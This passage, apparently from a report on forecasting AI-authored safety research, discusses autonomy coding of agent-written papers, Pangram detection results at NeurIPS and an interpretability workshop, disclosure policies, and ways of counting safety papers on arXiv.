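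The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but gave them up after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the project. Both projects finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

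People intervened three times, to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite. Together with the original goal, these interventions might well fit within ten short instructions. So the papers would probably pass the $1,000 bet's autonomy test, and only the requirement to be among the top 20 would exclude them. A question that counted every autonomous safety paper, regardless of quality, would count the personas paper the same as an important discovery.

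The bug repair alone could disqualify the papers under stricter wording. Metaculus' *How many named machine learning advancements will have been autonomously discovered* requires that AI systems make the discovery "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would exclude a project if someone restarted a crashed program. It would be better to exclude a project only if a human intervention changed the research.

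The rejections are limited evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon rapidly improve itself. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did have many of the same problems, but more capable models have come out since then, and the team couldn't use what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

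Autonomy and quality are still separate. The Riemann proof is an extraordinary result, but how autonomously the AI produced it is disputed. The two rejected papers are highly autonomous but poor. A question writer who wants good autonomous research has to require both, preferably with different evidence for each. Logs can show who made the decisions, and reviewers who haven't seen the logs can judge the paper.

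### A scale coded by research stage

One overall label hides where the human help came in. A resolver could instead code five stages of the research (question, design, execution, analysis and writing) on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **0:** people did the stage.
- **1:** people led it and AI helped.
- **2:** AI did it, but people influenced its content or presentation.
- **3:** AI did it, and people supplied at most resources, technical repairs or approval.

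Applied to the agent's personas paper, the scale gives:

| Stage | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The original authors wrote the research question | 0 |
| Design | The agent proposed hypotheses and chose the data and experiments | 3 |
| Execution | The agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, and people repaired a software bug | 3 |
| Analysis | The agent interpreted the results and dropped its main claim after a further test contradicted it | 3 |
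| Writing | The agent wrote every draft, and people asked for a more readable one | 2 |

The deadline extension is a borderline case. Extra time is a resource, so it doesn't lower any code. But people granted it after the agent had declared the paper finished and rated it a "Weak Reject", so humans decided the work should continue. The agent used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. A strict coder might therefore give design a 2. Two people should code each paper separately, and the criteria should specify what happens when they disagree.

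Setting a minimum code for each stage is better than adding the codes together, because different divisions of work can produce the same total. The personas paper scores 11 out of 15, but so would a paper where people designed the experiments and an agent did everything else, with the same request for a more readable draft. For example, a question could count a paper as AI-authored if design, execution and analysis all score 3 and writing scores at least 2. Humans could still choose the question, as the $1,000 bet allows. The personas paper would pass, while the Riemann proof would probably fail on design because Alpöge guided the approach. A stricter question could also require a 3 for choosing the question.

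The scale also needs a line for discarded attempts. Before the main experiments, Kirgis and colleagues ran a pilot on each question using the same model with its extended reasoning switched off, and decided the results weren't worth sending to the original authors. For the personas paper, the line would read "one pilot discarded by people, one main run submitted". A company that discarded 200 papers before submitting one could have the same five codes as the personas paper, and only this line would show how much of the judgement was human.

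## Checking authorship by disclosure and detection

To code the five stages of a project, a resolver needs evidence of who did each one, but few researchers publish their logs. For most papers, the evidence consists of the text, which software can scan for signs of machine writing, and a disclosure statement in which the authors describe how they used AI.

In 2026 the chairs of the NeurIPS Position Paper Track and the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop scanned every paper they received for AI writing. The NeurIPS chairs were enforcing a ban on it. The workshop chairs wanted to know how much of it they were receiving, and their analysis is probably the closest thing to a count of AI-written papers in any field of safety research.

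### How Pangram scores a paper

Both groups used Pangram, a commercial detector. In The Indian Express' *AI slop detector works well on text*, Pangram co-founder Max Spero explains that each chatbot has characteristic word choices. The company learns these patterns by collecting large amounts of text from each model. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Spero considers the detector essentially a black box, so the company can't explain in detail why it flagged a particular passage.

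Pangram first cuts a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The detector score is then

score = flagged windows / all windows.

A score of 100% means Pangram flagged every window, which can happen even if a human wrote many of the sentences. For example, a 3,000-word paper might alternate 150 words by an AI with 150 words by a human. If we assume for simplicity that the detector flags any window that is at least half AI-written, it flags all ten 300-word windows and the paper scores 100%. With 100-word windows, it flags two out of every three and the same paper scores 67%.

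Window length may also explain why informal tests of Pangram give such different results. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, mixed human and AI text in dozens of trials and always got 0% or 100%. The reporter for The Indian Express put a few AI-generated sentences into personal essays, and Pangram picked out those sentences. A passage short enough to fit into one window can only score 0% or 100%, so deBoer may have used shorter texts than the reporter did.

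Pangram rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. Alberto's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* reports that the company claims one such error in 10,000 test documents and one in 100,000 scientific papers that it had kept out of the training data. The Week's *Pangram* gives a more recent company figure of one in 24,000.

Outsiders have also found few errors in Pangram's results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago study, audited four detectors. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that only Pangram was accurate enough to base a policy on across all four AI models tested. The Authors Guild, an organisation for writers, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through Pangram, and all ten scored 0%. The Guild still advises against relying on any detector alone. Its test doesn't cover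 text that a human and an AI wrote together, which is the harder case for research papers.

### The NeurIPS ban on AI writing

Position papers argue for a point of view, so their value lies mostly in the reasoning and the prose. For 2026, the position paper track required the final paper to be "substantially written by human authors" and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors could use AI in the research behind the paper but had to declare how. An agent could therefore supply every idea without breaking the writing rule, as long as a human wrote the text.

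*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) is the chairs' account of how they enforced this. They compared the track with the previous year's, with the conference's evaluations and datasets track, and with FAccT, a fairness and accountability conference whose papers resemble position papers. The table gives the share of papers that reached each detector score.

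| Papers scanned | Window length | 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position Paper Track 2025 | About 300 words | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position Paper Track 2026 | About 300 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Position Paper Track 2026 | About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Evaluations and datasets 2025 | About 300 words | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Evaluations and datasets 2026 | About 300 words | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
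| FAccT 2022 | About 300 words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a forecasting question asked only what share of the 2026 position papers were "AI-written according to Pangram", a resolver could defend any answer from 2% to 70%.

The chairs shortened the windows because they worried that a long window might be flagged for a small amount of AI text. This cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter windows also make the detector worse at recognising AI text, so the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers and scanned those too. With the standard windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, seven scored at least 90% and none scored 100%. None reached 90% with 50-word windows, which the chairs decided against using.

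These ten papers help explain the drop. If AI had written all of every paper in the 42.7% group, about seven in ten of them, or 30% of all submissions, should have stayed above 90% with the shorter windows. Only 12.7% of submissions did, so most papers in that group were probably mixtures of human and AI text, although this estimate is based on only ten test papers from one chatbot.

The chairs also tested which kinds of AI help Pangram detects. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten pre-ChatGPT FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permissible AI help, such as proofreading or light copy-editing, even when the wording had changed a lot. It flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as expanding a one-sentence plan into a full passage. It never flagged human passages that the AI had completed if the AI supplied 20% or less of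 the text.

A question that relies on Pangram should specify the version (the chairs used 3.3.2), the window length, the probability cut-off and the score at which a paper counts. An old version may miss text from newer models, but if the question uses the latest version, the measure can change while the question is open. A resolver could run both versions on the same saved papers, and the criteria could specify which result decides the question if they disagree.

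### Who was rejected, and on what grounds

The chairs rejected 178 papers without review. For another 123, they asked the authors for evidence that people had written the papers. They combined the scores from the 100-word windows with other information.

| Detector score | Other grounds | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
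| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare any use | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

Fewer than half of the 178 rejections were based on the text alone. The 22 papers in the third row could have scored as low as 50%, and the chairs rejected them because the authors' declarations didn't match the scores. Roughly 300 other papers also scored 50% or more but went on to review, presumably because their authors had declared some AI use. Declaring AI use was safer, so authors who study these rules have a reason to declare more next time, whether or not they use more AI.

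The chairs report the figure 12.7% for two different groups. About 123 papers scored 90% or more, and exactly 123 papers scoring between 80% and 90% got a request for evidence. Anyone who quotes "12.7%" as a baseline in a question needs to specify the group.

One author whose paper the chairs had rejected complained on Reddit that nobody had calibrated the detector by measuring how often it was wrong about papers like these. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, a machine-written summary of the complaint, the author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The author concluded only that such scores are weak evidence, not that AI had written the chairs' papers.

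None of the chairs' papers would have reached the 80% or 90% thresholds. But if a chair had submitted the 69% paper and declared no AI use, it would have been rejected under the third rule. This comparison assumes the same window length, but the critic may well have used the longer standard windows, which give higher scores.

The chairs' account partly addresses the complaint about calibration, since none of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. If the detector made mistakes on 2% of purely human papers, the chance of it making none in 159 would be about 4%, so the true error rate for such papers is probably below 2%.

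There is much less evidence for papers that an AI had copy-edited, since the chairs tested each permissible use on only ten short passages. Zero flags in ten is compatible with an error rate as high as 26% per passage. Even at that rate, a long paper would almost never reach 90% by chance if the errors were independent. But the errors may be correlated, because one author's style runs through the whole paper. People may also have started to write more like chatbots since 2022. In The Week, the journalist Alex Kirshner describes rewriting his own sentences so that Pangram will classify them as human-written.

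The chairs acknowledged borderline cases but argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions, and that authors who use AI extensively should keep records to prove they used it properly. That rule is reasonable for a conference with too many submissions, but not for a forecasting question, where wrongly including a paper distorts the count as much as wrongly leaving one out. The chairs set their thresholds high to protect innocent authors, so their total probably understates how many papers AI wrote.

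Other organisers have been more cautious about detectors. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, for its 2026 conference ICLR decided to use them only to choose which papers its senior reviewers should examine, and not as evidence on their own.

Authors who received a request for evidence had until 15 June to respond. NeurIPS published its account before that date, so the number of successful appeals isn't in it. The chairs could have rejected anywhere from 18.4% of submissions for AI writing, if every appeal succeeded, to 31.1%, if none did. Anyone writing a question about this share has to specify whether it covers first or final decisions. Final decisions are only useful if the criteria also require the organisers to publish them.

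### AI prose and AI research

Even a perfect detector would only establish who wrote the words. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, used the NeurIPS case to work out how much a flag reveals about who did the thinking. She divides authors into three types:

- **Type A** authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing.
- **Type B** authors let AI do much of the thinking and the writing.
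- **Type C** authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up.

Let *p* with a subscript be each type's share of all papers. The detector almost never flags type A and almost always flags the other two, so the chance that a flagged paper is type B is approximately

P(B | flagged) ≈ *p*_B / (*p*_B + *p*_C).

Hullman supposes for illustration that 40% of papers are type A, 40% type B and 20% type C. Two thirds of flagged papers are then type B, and the other third are type C, where a human supplied the ideas. If wrongly rejecting a paper is twice as bad as wrongly letting one through, a conference should reject a flagged paper only when the probability that it is type B is above two thirds, which is exactly the probability in her example. Moving five percentage points from type A to type C lowers it to 62%, which is too low for the flag alone to justify rejection.

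In a footnote, she mentions type D authors, who take their ideas from AI and write the paper themselves, but leaves them out of the model because they seem much less likely. A question about AI-authored research has to include them, because the two Anthropic projects with human authors may have been close to type D.

With type D included, the share of papers that a detector flags is about *p*_B + *p*_C, while the share in which AI did the thinking is *p*_B + *p*_D. The detector therefore overstates the second share by

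*p*_C − *p*_D.

The detector can overestimate or underestimate AI's role, and the error can change over time. Suppose that in one year 15% of papers are type B, 25% type C and 5% type D. The detector flags 40%, although AI did the thinking in only 20%. A few years later, type B is still 15%, but type C has fallen to 5% and type D has risen to 35%. Now the detector flags 20%, although AI did the thinking in 50%. Someone relying on the detector would believe that AI's role had halved, when it had more than doubled.

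These numbers are invented, but a shift of this kind is plausible. Conferences that penalize AI prose give authors a reason to write the final text themselves or edit it until it passes. A Pangram subscription costs $20 a month, so authors can check their papers before submitting them. Hullman expects authors to put more effort into passing such a filter, which doesn't improve the research. After 178 public rejections, the 2027 position papers may well score lower even if AI contributes as much to them.

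Watermarks from some AI companies may soon provide another way to identify AI-written text. The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to put an invisible watermark in Claude's writing, in response to European Union rules on transparency. A watermark would probably be easier to explain to traders than a black-box score, but it would still miss type D papers and any text from companies that didn't use one.

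### 801 papers on interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say that our current lack of understanding causes significant problems for safety. Most definitions of safety research would include much of the field, though some papers have no particular safety purpose.

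The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, though the last two editions were only seven months apart. Its chairs checked the submissions to all three with the same version of Pangram and the same method that NeurIPS had used, and found that AI-generated writing had become more common over the three editions. The field was also growing for other reasons, and the chairs didn't try to separate the effect of AI from the rest.

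Some of the growth came from people submitting alone or submitting several papers. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Papers whose first author was also first author of another submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Both kinds of paper had higher detector scores than average. If AI tools let one person produce papers at this rate, a few determined people can shift the number of submissions.

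Papers that did better tended to have less of their text flagged, with a fairly smooth gradient from the rejected papers to the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best. Over 90% of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The answer to a question about the share of AI-written papers would therefore depend on which group the question covered.

Some numbers invented to fit this pattern show how large the difference could be. Suppose 200 of 800 submissions are heavily AI-written, and the workshop accepts 30% of those and 60% of the others. It then picks 30 spotlights, one of which is heavily AI-written.

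| Papers counted | Heavily AI-written | Share | "More than 20%?" | "More than 10%?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 200 of 800 | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted | 60 of 420 | 14% | No | Yes |
| Spotlight | 1 of 30 | 3% | No | No |

The share among submissions is the easiest to inflate, and many submissions may be useless. The share among spotlights is closer to what most forecasters care about, which is whether AI contributes to work that experts value. But with 30 spotlights, one paper moves the share by more than three percentage points. The share among accepted papers is a reasonable compromise if the criteria define acceptance. In 2026 the workshop had room for about 200 posters at the venue and accepted more papers as virtual posters because they met its standard. A question written before that decision might not have specified whether virtual posters counted.

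Acceptance also depends on who writes the reviews. In 2026 half of the workshop's reviews had at least one flagged passage, and 17% were flagged throughout. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one clearly AI-generated review and one clearly human one. On average, the AI-generated reviews rated these papers 1.38 points higher than the human reviews did. If more reviewers have chatbots write their reviews, AI-written papers could make up a larger share of accepted papers even if the submissions are no better.

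The contrast between spotlights and rejected papers doesn't show that AI does poor research. The chairs pointed out that Pangram measures writing style and can't tell whether authors used AI in other parts of the work. They also noted that coding agents can now do much of the technical work on a doctoral-level project. The best teams may be using agents for nearly all their experiments and writing the papers by hand, in which case the spotlights would contain a good deal of AI research despite having very little AI-written text.

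The chairs used Pangram to find suspicious abstracts and another program to find invented references, and then one of them looked at every flagged paper. They did not treat a high score as proof of a bad paper. At this stage they rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly fabricated citations. Because these papers were rejected for obvious carelessness, it would be a mistake to use that figure as a count of AI-written papers.

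### What authors disclose

Disclosure statements can cover the parts of research that a detector can't see. ICLR's rules for 2027 are among the most detailed. They list common research tasks and say for each whether authors must disclose AI help or whether disclosure is only recommended. Sorted by the five stages of research, some of the main entries are:

| Stage | Authors must disclose | Disclosure is only recommended |
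|---|---|---|
| Question | Proposing or refining hypotheses | Discovering topics, identifying gaps, brainstorming |
| Design | Designing experiments or giving feedback on them | Suggesting experimental parameters |
| Execution | Implementing methods, generating synthetic data | Creating or editing code |
| Analysis | Interpreting results | Creating or modifying figures |
| Writing | Translating, helping to write proofs | Drafting parts of the paper, editing it for readability |

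An AI could therefore find the topic and draft the paper without the authors having to disclose either use. The authors must also decide whether an agent that wrote all the code was "implementing methods", which requires disclosure, or creating code, which doesn't.

The larger problem is that the rules cover which tasks involved AI but not how much of each task the AI did. A researcher who asked a chatbot to comment on a planned experiment and one who let an agent design every experiment can both write that they used AI for "research methodology". On the scale from 0 to 3 for each stage, a resolver can use such a statement to tell a 0 from a higher score, but not a 1 from a 3. ICLR encourages authors to add as much detail as they want, and its sample statement includes details such as two authors testing the AI's code. Some authors will add this kind of detail, but a resolver can't count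 on it.

These statements would still support a narrower question, such as what share of ICLR 2027's accepted safety papers disclose AI help with all three of designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. The statements are part of the papers, so anyone could check the count. Among papers with honest disclosures, the count would be an upper limit on those in which AI did all three stages, because it would also include papers where AI helped only a little with each.

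Disclosure rules change too often for easy comparisons between years or conferences. ICLR summarised its 2026 policy as requiring authors to disclose any use of a language model. A forum post, *ICLR 2026*, quotes a narrower version, which asked for a description when a model's role was large enough for it to be "regarded as a contributor". An author who had used a chatbot to polish a few paragraphs would have to disclose it under the first wording but not the second. NeurIPS told authors in 2025 that they didn't need to declare AI used only for writing, editing or formatting, so the lack of a disclosure in those papers is no evidence that a human wrote them.

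arXiv's rule for preprints is looser. Its *Policy for authors’ use of generative AI language tools* requires authors to report significant use of sophisticated tools but leaves them to judge what is significant. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, and that arXiv's scientific director wants "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. According to research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), even this rule may be impossible to police at scale. An AI-authored paper with correct references wouldn't trigger the penalty, so arXiv's suspensions can't serve as a count of AI-authored papers either.

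Authors often say very little about their use of AI, even when a conference requires a statement. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose their use of AI. He found the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless", and only a few of the well-meaning authors gave enough detail to be of any value. Of the 42 papers he was responsible for, he judged at least 12 to be low-quality and heavily AI-written, and half of those were hard to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the empty proofs further on.

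The clearest case at SODA came out by accident. In their reply to the reviewers, one paper's authors confirmed that AI had generated the whole submission and that they had never read it, because they were testing whether such a paper could get past human referees. The paper would meet almost any definition of AI-authored, but the resolver would have known only because the authors admitted it in confidential correspondence and Kretschmer later described that correspondence.

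Mathematics has gone furthest towards routine disclosure. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. A contribution can be anything from finding a reference to proving the main theorem, so this figure is not the share of new mathematics that is AI-authored. Kretschmer disclosed using AI to check facts and find sources for his own essay, but he wrote all of the text himself.

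The figure doesn't even establish how many mathematicians use AI. The share of papers that disclose it is

share disclosing = share using AI × share of users who disclose.

If half of papers disclose AI use, that could mean that half used AI and all of those disclosed it, or that every paper used AI and only half disclosed it. If the share rose to 70% next year, a forecaster couldn't tell whether mathematicians were using AI more or had become more willing to disclose it. A disclosure question is still worth asking as long as its title makes clear that it's about disclosure. "What share of papers will disclose AI use?" is much easier to resolve than "What share will AI write?", and it misleads only people who treat the two questions as the same.

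### Version histories and interviews

In its 123 requests for evidence, NeurIPS asked for more than a declaration. Authors had to supply an online copy of the paper with its version history and mark three points in it: the text before they used AI, the text just after the AI's most substantial edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked its edits. The chairs would consider well-justified alternatives, and they expect version histories like these to become standard.

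Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* gives similar advice for students. It compares a flag to a metal detector going off, a reason to look further, and suggests checking the revision history and talking to the writer.

A version history shows when words entered a document, but not where the ideas came from. An author could ask an AI for an argument, type it out by hand and save it as the "before AI" draft. An honest author who drafted the paper offline might have no history to show.

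The same kind of record would be more useful for checking a claim that AI did write a paper. If Autoscience had published Carl's unedited draft of the paper on refusals alongside the submitted version, a resolver could have checked in a few minutes how much people had changed. A question's criteria could accept a company's claim of AI authorship only if the company released both versions and the experiment logs. This would exclude papers whose authors prefer not to say that AI wrote them.

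Interviews can test whether the named authors understand their own paper. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk about them, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report. He asked basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, and more technical ones. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer the basic questions. All ten papers were still rejected.

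Failing such an interview is good evidence that the author didn't do the work, though it doesn't prove that an AI did. Passing is weaker evidence of human authorship, because someone who had carefully read an AI's paper could answer the questions. Shah chose from papers that were already in trouble, so the results are weak evidence about submissions in general.

A resolver could still use interviews or logs on a random sample of papers. The sample should include papers that Pangram didn't flag, because a detector will miss AI research that a human wrote up. Getting people to take part is difficult. When the interpretability workshop's chairs asked for permission to publish heavily flagged abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused. Three of Shah's ten papers didn't lead to an interview, because one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. The result for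 Shah's sample would be 30% if those three counted as human work and 60% if they counted as AI work, so the criteria have to specify in advance how to count a paper when its author doesn't answer.

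## Deciding which papers are safety research and counting them all

Even with perfect records of who did the work, a resolver needs to know which papers are about safety, and how many there are, to calculate what share of them are AI-authored. The 801 submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshop were easy to classify because their authors had chosen the topic by submitting there. Across a whole field, somebody has to sort the papers using search terms, trained software or a panel of experts.

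### Metaculus' arXiv counts

Since December 2020, Metaculus has run a series of questions on how many preprints about "AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability" will appear on arXiv. Explainability research tries to give people understandable reasons for a model's output. Three of the questions have resolved.

| Period | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
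| December 2020 to June 2021 | 287 | 239–338 | 260 |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 583 | 497–689 | 560 |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,184–1,763 | 1,211 |

Metaculus ran the six-month question as part of a tournament on AI progress, and 84 people submitted forecasts. Only 39 did so for the one-year question and 31 for the two-year one. The results were 9%, 4% and 17% below the median forecasts, but each fell within the middle half of the forecast. Because the periods overlap, these misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

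Forecasters also guessed too high on other topics. Metaculus (2021) asked how many arXiv papers on natural language processing there would be over a year, and the forecast was 9,585 while the result was 8,066. For few-shot learning, in which a model learns from a handful of examples, the Metaculus forecast was 1,787 and the result was 1,671. People probably expected AI research to keep growing faster than it did.

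Subtracting the one-year result from the two-year result leaves about 650 papers for the second year, a rise of roughly 16%. This is only approximate because the periods don't line up exactly. The final Metaculus estimate for the question covering 2021 through 2026 is 7,121, which would require much faster growth. The first two years had about 1,210 papers, so the remaining four would need about 5,900. At a constant growth rate, that means 36% a year, reaching about 2,200 papers in 2026.

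Forecasters were still very unsure about this total in early 2025, when four of the six years were over. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from about 4,700 to 10,150. Anyone with the search query could have counted the first four years in a few minutes, leaving only two to predict. Some of the 75 forecasters had probably not updated for years, and others may never have run the search.

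Metaculus also has a ten-year version of the question, to February 2031, with an estimate of 14,500. Together, the two estimates imply about 1,800 papers a year after 2026, fewer than the 2,200 implied for 2026 itself. Probably few forecasters expected the field to shrink. Different people answered the two questions, so the medians needn't be consistent. Both questions closed in the first half of 2025, so neither estimate reflects agents that can write hundreds of papers.

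The question on 2021 through 2026 is due to resolve on 31 December 2026, the last day of the period it covers. Papers submitted in the final days may not be on the site by then. At about six papers a day, the delay would barely change a total of 7,000, but it could change the answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold close to the true count.

### Printing the query

Web searches turned up no copy of the search query behind these results. This is a serious gap because the main attraction of the series is that anyone should be able to repeat the count. The title gives three terms, but a resolver would also need to know whether to search titles, abstracts or every field, whether "explainable" counts as well as "explainability", and whether to search all of arXiv or only computer science.

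A complete query for a future question could read:

- **Words:** "AI safety" OR "interpretability" OR "explainability"
- **Fields:** title and abstract
- **Subject:** computer science, including papers cross-listed from other subjects
- **Dates:** first submitted from 1 January to 31 December 2027
- **Search run on:** 31 January 2028, with the list of results saved

This example query is not Metaculus' own. The date rule matters because authors can post new versions of a paper for years. Without the last line, an author could add "AI safety" to an abstract in 2029 and change the answer to a question about 2027.

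RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) handled these details better in a question about all AI papers posted on arXiv from July to September 2020. A paper counted if its authors filed it under at least one of five categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics. The question named the organisation that would receive the arXiv data and count the papers. Nine days before the period ended, the organisers clarified that revised papers would keep their original submission date. The final count was 10,808 papers.

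Authors can file one paper under several arXiv categories, so adding up the five category totals would count some papers more than once. RAND avoids this by counting papers that have any of the five labels. But none of these labels identifies safety research, so counting safety papers also requires keywords, a classifier or human judgement.

### Why a fixed query drifts

Two people who run the same query on the same saved data will get the same number, whatever they think safety research is. This is an advantage over a panel. But the query's search terms stay fixed while researchers change what they work on and what they call it.

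*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, observes that the field's problems and methods closely follow the development of machine learning. Zochi's paper was about red-teaming, and Anthropic's agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. Both are safety topics, but an abstract on either could omit all three of Metaculus' terms. A paper that explains why a bank's software refused a loan can match "explainability" but have nothing to do with keeping advanced AI under control.

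Two rates describe how well a query works. Recall is the share of true safety papers that the query finds, and precision is the share of its results that really are safety papers. If *T* is the true number of safety papers, the query will return

*N* = *T* × recall / precision.

Suppose a field has 1,000 safety papers, and the query has 60% recall and 50% precision. It returns 1,200 results. A few years later the field has doubled to 2,000 papers, but half of them use new vocabulary, so recall has fallen to 30%. The query still returns 1,200 results. To a forecaster, the field would seem to have stopped growing. If there were 60 AI-authored papers in each year, their share would appear to stay at 5%, although their true share had halved.

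Adding more words to a keyword search improves recall but lowers precision. "Robustness", for example, would help find safety papers, since *AI Alignment* lists it as one of its four objectives, alongside interpretability, controllability and ethicality. But it would also match a reinforcement learning paper whose abstract mentions robustness to noise. That paper is labelled "not TAI safety research" in *TAI safety research*, a dataset of papers labelled by whether they concern the safety of very powerful AI. It is about making training more stable on simulated control tasks, and a keyword search can't distinguish that kind of robustness from the kind safety researchers mean.

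A question writer could update the search terms every year, but then a jump in the count might come from the new terms. It's probably best to run the old and new queries on the same year's papers and publish both totals. If the old query finds 1,200 papers and the new one finds 1,800, then 600 of any increase comes from the change of query. For a question about a single year, it's simpler to choose the terms close to the start of that year and not change them.

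### Asking a panel what is relevant

The consultancy Arb Research has proposed a question that addresses the weakness of keywords: what percentage of a random set of papers that claim to be about "alignment" will a panel judge relevant to the risk of AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people? The panelists would be researchers who do technical work on that risk.

A keyword count could be corrected by estimating the search's precision, which is the share of returned papers that are relevant. Suppose a query returns 2,200 papers and a panel finds 40 of a random 100 relevant. The estimate is then 880 relevant papers. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the true number could plausibly be from about 670 to 1,090. A sample of 400 would halve the margin but take four times as much reading.

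The panel wouldn't see any paper that never claims to be about alignment, so we can't use its answer to estimate recall. It would also apply a narrower definition than many people want. A paper on stopping a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice is safety research by most accounts, but researchers who study AI takeover could reasonably call it irrelevant. *AI Alignment*, in contrast, deliberately uses a broad definition and acknowledges that the boundaries of alignment are often vague and disputed.

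The strictness of the panel affects the AI-authored share only if AI-authored papers are more or less likely than the others to be on topic. If the panel keeps 40% of all papers and 40% of the AI-authored ones, 60 out of 2,200 becomes 24 out of 880, and the share stays at 2.7%. If agents mostly worked on well-defined alignment problems that people had given them, the panel might keep 48 of the 60, and the share would double to 5.5%. If people used agents to turn out papers with fashionable words in the abstract, it might keep 12, for a share of 1.4%.

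Panel members can also disagree with their own earlier decisions. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel set out in 2020 to list research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors compare organisations. Both technical and strategy papers qualified if they were "motivated by, and substantively informing" the challenge of making such AI safe.

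In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader then suggested papers missing from the list by several researchers, including Dan Hendrycks. One of the database's creators replied that Hendrycks's papers were very borderline, and thought they would exist even if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. The creator added the suggested papers anyway, but guessed that the next year's review would drop them for being too concerned with near-term problems. A forecasting question that counted entries in the database could therefore have had a different answer each year for the same set of papers.

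The motivation rule makes sense for donors, who want to know which groups care about the problem, but it's awkward for papers by AI agents. A judge could look at the motives of the person who set the goal, but that person may have typed only one sentence. The judge could instead rely on the introduction, but a language model can add a paragraph about catastrophic risk to any paper in seconds. For AI-authored work, it would be better to ask only whether the findings inform the problem.

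When there are too many papers to read, question writers usually rely on a sample. One example is the market *Will interpretability be commonplace in physics papers relying on machine learning*, copied from Manifold. It covers arXiv papers in physics and astronomy whose title or abstract contains "machine learning" or a suitable equivalent. For a yes resolution, at least 80% of them must use inherently interpretable methods or give explainability at least a paragraph and a figure. If there are too many papers to assess, the market resolves based on a representative sample.

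The paragraph-and-figure rule is good because it gives a judge something to look for. The phrase "a suitable equivalent" is weaker because it leaves the denominator undefined. The market also accepts any period of at least a month before the end of 2025, so there are many periods in which the share could cross 80%, and in a small sample it could easily do so by luck.

Sampling works much better for a threshold of 80% than for AI-authored safety papers, which may be rare. If 2% of papers qualify, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. The resolver would do better to search the whole set for AI-authored papers, using disclosure statements and company announcements, and to use the random sample to estimate how many the search missed.

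### Training a classifier

Software can screen every paper, which a panel can't do. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected alignment research from several media and trained a classifier on it. They ran the classifier over arXiv's artificial intelligence category and treated a paper as alignment research if it scored above 75%. This method can find papers that use none of the expected words, as long as they resemble papers in the collection.

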